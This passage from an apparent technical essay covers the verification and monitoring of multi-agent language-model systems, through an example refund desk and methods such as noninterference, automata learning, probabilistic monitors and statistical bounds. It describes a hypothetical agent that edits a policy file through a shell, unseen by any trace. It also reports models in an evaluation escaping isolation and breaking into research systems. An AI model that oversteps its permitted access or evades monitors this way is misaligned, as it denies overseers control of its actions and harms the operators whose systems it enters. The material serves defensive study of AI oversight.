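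A monitor that watches one run therefore cannot detect the leak, however complete its view. The earlier proof that used CHAOS to cover every possible model also fails here. It relied on a model's traces all being among those of CHAOS, but the two desks show that this is not enough, since the first desk's traces are all among those of the second.

Sampling also causes difficulty because Goguen and Meseguer define noninterference for machines that always give the same response to the same inputs. A language model might write either line for either customer, but the bank would still learn something if best wishes were much more likely for sick customers.

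For ordinary software, a designer can prove noninterference one step at a time. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, starts by grouping the system's states, for each observer, into those that look alike to that observer. Three conditions are then enough:

- States that look alike to an observer give that observer the same output.
- If two states look alike to an observer, they still do after the same action in both.
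- An action that must not affect an observer leads to a state that looks the same to that observer as the one before.

The remark is such an action. Once it is in the context Payer's model uses to write the reference line, nobody can show that the model would have written the same line without it. The designer can meet the third condition by keeping the remark out of that context.

Rushby also discusses policies that permit influence only along certain routes. In one example, a device encrypts the body of each message but sends the address through an unencrypted bypass, because the network has to read it. The policy requires all information to go through either the encryption or the bypass. Rushby notes that what the bypass may let through is a separate problem. The refund desk has the same gap, because a free-text note in Checker's report can carry the customer's remark to Payer by a permitted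 route.

Even a narrow channel can leak information. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program. The program's owner must receive a copy of the bill, so the program could encode the data there. Restricting the bill's form reduces the possible leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes much stronger measures. Lampson calls the bill a legitimate channel. A covert channel is one not intended to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on the load of a shared computer. At the refund desk, the time Payer takes before paying is a covert channel, and a trace without times doesn't record it.

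The number of possible messages limits how much a single message can carry. With *n* possibilities, the limit is log₂ *n* bits.

| Message | Possible contents | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| approved or refused | 2 | 1 bit |
| one of eight reason codes | 8 | 3 bits |
| an amount from 1 to 1,000 euros | 1,000 | about 10 bits |
| 1,000 tokens of text, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | about 16,600 bits |

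The last limit is about two kilobytes, enough for a typical customer's entire message. Most token sequences within that limit are nonsense, so the real capacity is lower by an unknown amount. A filter that looks for the word "hospital" would miss "please don't ring before the ward round". Shortening the text lowers the limit, but even a choice between two polite phrases can reveal whether someone is ill.

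The surest fix for the reference line is to have ordinary software write it as "Refund" followed by the number, and to show Payer only the number and the amount. This works because Payer doesn't need the remark. Checker might need it if the shop gives sick customers longer to return goods. Anyone who knows that policy can then infer from an approval after the normal deadline that the customer was probably ill. Noninterference fails because the shop wanted the decision to depend on the illness, so the shop can only choose who sees the result.

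Goguen and Meseguer also leave out what readers can infer from information they are allowed to have. For instance, an unusual refund amount may identify the product. Lampson's rule of total isolation forbids a confined program from calling any other program. This would stop leaks through such calls, but Lampson considers it "quite impractical". When some leakage is acceptable, Lampson suggests limiting the capacity of covert channels as a less demanding alternative. A shop could do this by using fixed reason codes and paying refunds at set times of day, but refunds would then be slower and explanations less helpful.

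### Actions outside the description

Suppose Payer can open a shell on the computer that stores the refund policy. While handling request 17, it meets a claim format it cannot process and gets around it by editing the policy file. From then on, Checker correctly quotes a policy that nobody at the shop wrote, and Approver relies on these quotations. Every later trace satisfies R1 to R5, and none of them shows the edit, because the description has no event for it.

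The earlier proofs excluded such actions by assumption, but real agents sometimes take them. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* cites the incident as an example of agents gaining access beyond the boundaries their designers intended. The paper's test for ability without authority would not detect the edit to the policy file either, unless the designer had included that edit as a transition in the net.

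A designer can search for some of these gaps. *Evaluating the Exploitability of Implicit Interactions in Distributed Systems* (Jaskolka, 2020) uses an algebraic description of each agent to list every chain through which one agent can affect another, either by messages or through a shared environment such as a common variable. Any chain that is not part of the intended design is an implicit interaction, which an attacker might exploit. The search finds a chain from Payer to Checker only if the refund desk's description includes the policy file and Payer's access to it. The method also needs a program for each agent that shows which variables the agent reads and writes, and nobody has such a program for a language model.

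Adding events to the list helps with known gaps, but no one can be sure that the list is complete. In 1973, Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and programs then did not look for new ways to finish a task, as AI agents can.

Taking abilities away is safer. If Payer runs in an environment where its only tool is the payment function, with no shell, files or network, far fewer actions can fall outside the description. The environment may still have flaws, so a careful shop would add a second, independent barrier, such as making the policy file read-only for every agent.

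This remedy has a bigger drawback than any of the others, because an agent is often useful precisely when it does something its designer did not list. For example, when a bank returns a payment, a Payer with a browser and access to the customer's file might discover that two digits of the account number are swapped. A Payer with only the payment function can report that the payment failed, but the customer must wait until a person has time to investigate.

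## Can a model of the agent's behaviour be learned from observation?

When a designer cannot list in advance what Payer will do, one proposal is to record its behaviour, fit a finite model to the records, and use that model in place of the process that may do anything. The fitted model has far fewer traces, so a checker could prove more about the desk, perhaps even that most claims get an answer. But the proof applies to the real desk only as far as the model matches the real Payer.

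### Learning by asking questions

For software with finitely many states, an algorithm can find an exact model. The best-known one is L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the system accepts a particular sequence of events. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed model is right and, if it is wrong, returns a sequence on which the model and the system differ.

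Suppose the shop has an old, undocumented payment tool and wants to know which calls it accepts for claim 17. Each call is either an approval notice (A) or a payment order (P). Unknown to the learner, the tool accepts a payment only if an approval has arrived since the last payment. A sequence counts as accepted if the tool accepts every call in it.

The learner starts with the shortest sequences. The tool accepts A but refuses P, and the simplest model that fits has two states and never accepts a payment. The learner proposes this model and gets the counterexample AP. A payment order is therefore acceptable after A but not at the start, so the two situations must be different states. To tell such states apart, the learner now also asks whether the tool would accept one more P:

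| Sequence | Accepted | Accepted with P added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | nothing to pay |
| A | yes | yes | approved |
| P | no | no | refused |
| AP | yes | no | nothing to pay |

Sequences with the same answers lead to the same state. AA and APA have the same answers as A, and nothing follows a refusal, so the model has three states and is correct. In general, if the smallest exact model has *n* states, L\* makes at most *n* − 1 wrong proposals. The model accepts APAP, so a second approval of claim 17 leads to a second payment, which breaks R4.

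### Black-box checking

In practice nobody can answer the equivalence queries. Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis replaced them with tests in a method from 1999 called black-box checking:

1. Learn a model with membership queries.
2. Check the model against the rule.
3. If the model breaks the rule, try the offending sequence on the real system. Either the system does the same and the fault is real, or the sequence is a counterexample that improves the model.
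4. If the model obeys the rule, test the real system for any difference from the model, and return to step 1 if there is one.

The last step can take a very large number of tests. The designer must assume a maximum number of states, *N*. If the model has *n* states and there are *k* possible inputs, the designer must test about *k*^(*N* − *n* + 1) input sequences from each state. With ten inputs and up to five undiscovered states, that is a million sequences per state. Fewer tests would miss some systems that behave exactly like the model until they receive one particular sequence, like a combination lock.

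For a language model, a customer's sentence could be such a combination, and there are far too many sentences to try, so the designer can only sample. Angluin's paper includes a sampled version of the equivalence query. If the first proposed model agrees with the system on about 3,700 random sequences, the designer can be 95% confident that it is wrong on at most one in a thousand sequences drawn the same way.

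The same membership query can also get different answers, because a language model samples its output, and that output depends on text that an event such as approve(17, 40) leaves out.

### Learning from recorded runs

Work on language-model agents mostly starts from logs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds a model with one state for each kind of activity, plus a starting state. An arrow leads from one activity to another if the second has directly followed the first in the logs. The researchers do not claim to recover the process that generated the runs, because E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that examples of a system's behaviour are not enough for that in general.

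Across twelve public datasets, the learned models had only 7 to 43 states and could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs. On a set of customer-service tasks, one model built from the runs of four language models could follow the runs of each. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the order of actions more than the choice of language model does. However, failing runs fitted the learned models as well as successful ones did, so the researchers needed further measurements to predict failure, such as how improbable each step was. With these, their best predictor ranked a failing run as riskier than a successful one in 94% of pairs.

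Because each state records only the last activity, the model can allow runs that never happened. Suppose Payer looks up a customer's account after an approval, to make the payment, and after a refusal, to send a letter. Both look-ups become the same state, so the model allows a refusal, then a look-up, then a payment. Checking the model can therefore raise a false alarm, which only wastes time. It can also miss a real violation, which is more dangerous. To remove digressions, the method deletes any arrow that occurs only once in the logs, unless it is the only way out of its state. If Payer once paid directly after a report, without an approval, the model would satisfy the approval rule even though Payer had broken it.

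The method in *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) would probably avoid the invented run. A language model first sorts the agent's commands and their results into categories. An older learning algorithm, Alergia, then merges two states only if what follows them looks statistically similar, so with enough data the two look-ups would stay separate. *ATLAS* tests the method on an agent that breaks into deliberately vulnerable computers. A much smaller language model succeeded in 17 of 60 attempts with the best kind of hint drawn from the learned models, and in 3 of 60 without hints.

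There were 20 runs for each computer. In one case, every path in the learned model led to success, but an agent that fails one run in eight would still succeed 20 times in a row about 7% of the time.

### Adding probabilities

A Markov chain gives each transition between states a probability that depends only on the current state. In *Modelling Multi-Level Learning in Multi-Agent-Systems with Stochastic Nets-within-Nets*, Köhler-Bußmeier, Capra and Rölke describe such probabilities as an abstraction from the agent's real decision logic. This abstraction suits an agent whose logic nobody can write down.

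Suppose the logs contain 1,000 visits to the state "approved". Payer paid the right amount 940 times, asked Checker a question 58 times and paid a wrong amount twice. After a question it always returned to "approved". If *x* is the probability that an approval eventually leads to a wrong payment, then

*x* = 0.002 + 0.058*x*, so *x* = 0.002 / 0.942 ≈ 0.0021.

A larger chain has one such equation for each state. Let *Q* contain the probabilities of moves between unfinished states, and let *r* contain each state's probability of moving directly to a wrong payment. Then *x* = *r* + *Qx*, so *x* = (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹*r*. Probabilistic model checkers, such as the programs PRISM and Storm, solve these equations and can also compute other probabilities, such as that of a wrong payment within ten steps.

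*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates a model of the agent's behaviour while the agent works and passes it to the model checker Storm. The model is a Markov decision process, in which the agent chooses an action and only the outcome is random. Storm can compute the highest or lowest probability of an event over all the ways the agent could choose. The model is a compromise between a Markov chain and a process that may do anything, because the agent can make any choice that appears in the logs but no others. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, attached to an agent that repairs programs, and Koohestani gives no figures for its accuracy. The developer has to define the states by hand.

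### Choosing the states

A later system, *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), learns the states from the logs. It builds a decision tree of questions about recorded variables, such as whether the agent has written any files, and at each branch picks the question whose answer best predicts the agent's next tool. In a test with 1,000 ordinary runs and 1,000 runs with planted anomalies, it detected runs of unusual length and runs with unusual ratios of reading to writing. It also raised many false alarms about the ratios, apparently because some states covered too many different situations. Koohestani and colleagues have not yet built the step that would split such states.

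At the refund desk, the tree would probably not test whether the amounts match, which R1 depends on. If a careless Payer calls the payment tool either way, that test does not help predict the next tool, so right and wrong payments would end up in the same state. The two probabilities that the system computes, the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure, are also optimistic because both assume the best possible choices. For R1, the shop would want the highest probability of a wrong payment.

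Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, take the states from the safety rule itself. If a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, the state records whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time is up. For R1, the state would record whether the amounts match. The monitor intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. It can stop the agent or warn it and let it plan again. The test used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, in a simulated household:

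| Monitor | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stops the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stops the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warns the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings gave a much better trade-off than the strictest stopping rule, but they relied on probabilities based on only 30 runs per task. Wang and Wei calculate that certifying the household models to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Even that margin of error would be far too coarse for a payment rule. In a separate test on a self-driving system, a threshold of 0.7 gave the earliest warning, 38.7 seconds before a violation, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe drive. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but some warnings came less than a second before the violation.

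More runs would not correct a bad choice of states. The calculation assumes that the future depends only on the current state, which Wang and Wei name as a main threat to their results. Designers can partly test this assumption. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) groups similar steps into states, fits a chain to them, and applies two checks. The first compares the predicted and observed times to success, and the second tests whether also knowing the previous state improves the predictions. In 15 simulated sets of runs where the next step depended on the last two states, the first check found no problem, but the second rejected all 15 chains. The second check could still miss dependence on much earlier steps, such as when an agent uses a note it wrote to itself a week before. The validation used only simulated runs, leaving real benchmark runs for future work.

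### How much do clean runs prove?

The shop can avoid choosing states by running the whole desk *n* times and counting violations. If a violation occurs with probability *p* in each run, independently of the others, the probability of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the result is

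*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean runs, the true rate could therefore still be one violation in a thousand. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 claims a month could make ten wrong payments a month. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean runs. The shop needs no such runs if the payment tool compares the amounts itself.

The bound also assumes that the shop tests one fixed design. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a prompt, each of which causes one violation per thousand runs, and keeps any version that completes 3,000 runs without a violation. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

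### Combining three agents

Suppose Intake, Checker and Payer each keep their contract in at least 99% of the desk's runs. Each breaks it in at most 1%, so at least one of them does in at most 3%. All three therefore keep their contracts in at least 97% of runs, however their failures are related. If each agent fails in exactly 1% of runs, the joint figure depends on that relation:

| How the failures are related | All three keep their contracts |
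|---|---|
| they never occur in the same run | 97% |
| they are independent | 97.03% |
| they always occur in the same run | 99% |

To claim more than 97%, the shop needs evidence about which failures occur together. Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues explain that, for agents' choices, independent probabilities can be multiplied but coordinated ones require a joint distribution. For three agents that each keep or break a contract, a joint distribution has seven separate probabilities instead of three, and the number roughly doubles with each further agent. The simplest evidence is a test of the complete desk, where about 300 clean runs of all three agents together directly support a joint figure of 99%. With 300 clean runs of each agent separately, each of the three bounds would have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the shop's confidence in all three might be only 85%.

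Failures that coincide raise the joint figure, but they are a problem if one agent is there to catch another's mistakes. If Intake fails in 1% of runs and Checker independently misses 1% of problems, both fail in one run out of 10,000. If the same odd sentence misleads both, perhaps because they use the same language model, both fail in one run out of 100. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute an upper bound on the probability of violating a policy that relies on fallible checks, such as a detector of personal data. The bound holds however the checks are correlated.

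### What makes the bounds fail

These figures all describe the inputs and agents in the test. Suppose Payer types the amount itself and always gets dollar claims wrong, and that one in a thousand test claims is in dollars. There is a 5% chance that 3,000 test runs include no dollar claims. If the shop then opens an American website and dollar claims rise to one in ten, a tenth of all claims lead to a wrong payment.

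Repeating the same tests does not solve this. A shop that runs 30 test claims 100 times each has 3,000 runs but has tried only 30 claims. If some claims always fail and others never do, the bound for new claims is about 3/30, or 10%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a way to detect this pattern. If repeated attempts all succeed more often than independent attempts would, they probably share some hidden condition, such as the task's difficulty.

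An attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Even a customer who tries wordings at random, each with a one in a thousand chance of causing a wrong payment, has a 63% chance of causing at least one within 1,000 attempts. Once the customer finds a wording that works reliably, they can keep using it, and the rate measured in the test no longer predicts how often wrong payments will occur.

A new version of the language model needs new tests. Cho and colleagues found that four models took actions in much the same order, but that failure predictors trained on one model worked less well on another. Given one failing and one successful run, a predictor ranked the failing run as riskier about 88% of the time when the runs came from the model it was trained on, and about 79% of the time when they came from a different model.

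Finally, the bounds assume that one run does not affect the next. If agents read each other's work, a single accepted mistake can change how the others behave, as when cheating spread through Vaid's teams. A rate measured on agents working alone is then weak evidence about the team. Similarly, 3,000 runs with a shared memory may contain much less information than 3,000 separate ones.

### Verifying the network itself

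For small neural networks, a solver can examine the agent's actual calculations instead of observing its behaviour. Michael Akintunde, Elena Botoeva, Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio developed such a method around 2020 for agents controlled by networks of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum *x* of its inputs and outputs *y* = max(0, *x*). Four inequalities express this exactly:

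*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *x*, *y* ≤ *Md*, *y* ≤ *x* + *M*(1 − *d*).

Here *d* is 0 or 1, and *M* is at least as large as the largest absolute value *x* can take. If *d* is 0, the inequalities force *y* to be 0, and if *d* is 1, they force *y* to equal *x*. The designer writes these inequalities for every unit, adds a copy of the network for every time step, and describes the environment and the violation in the same way. A solver then searches for values that satisfy all of these constraints. If none exist, the rule holds for every input in the given range.

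One test case was an aircraft collision-avoidance system with networks of about a hundred units each. The method covers a fixed number of steps. Without such a limit, provably no algorithm can decide in general whether the system can reach a bad state. The approach also extends to several agents that combine neural perception with ordinary control rules.

Nothing comparable seems to exist for language models. Each unit in a network can double the number of cases the solver must consider, and a language model has billions of parameters and runs once for every token it writes. Koohestani wrote in 2025 that network verification methods struggle to scale and that exhaustively verifying a large language model is computationally infeasible. In 2026, Dantas and colleagues found no approach to safe language-model agents that was sound, complete and scalable while also capturing the intended meaning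 and keeping the agent useful.

Faster solvers would not be enough, because the rule to be checked must be written as an inequality between numbers, such as the rule that two aircraft must stay 100 feet apart. Nobody can write an inequality that defines which amount a customer is requesting in a message. The shop could still use the method for a decision based only on numbers. For example, a small network could use the amount of a claim and the age of the purchase to decide whether a second person should approve the refund. A solver could then check that the network never waives the second approval for a claim over 500 euros.
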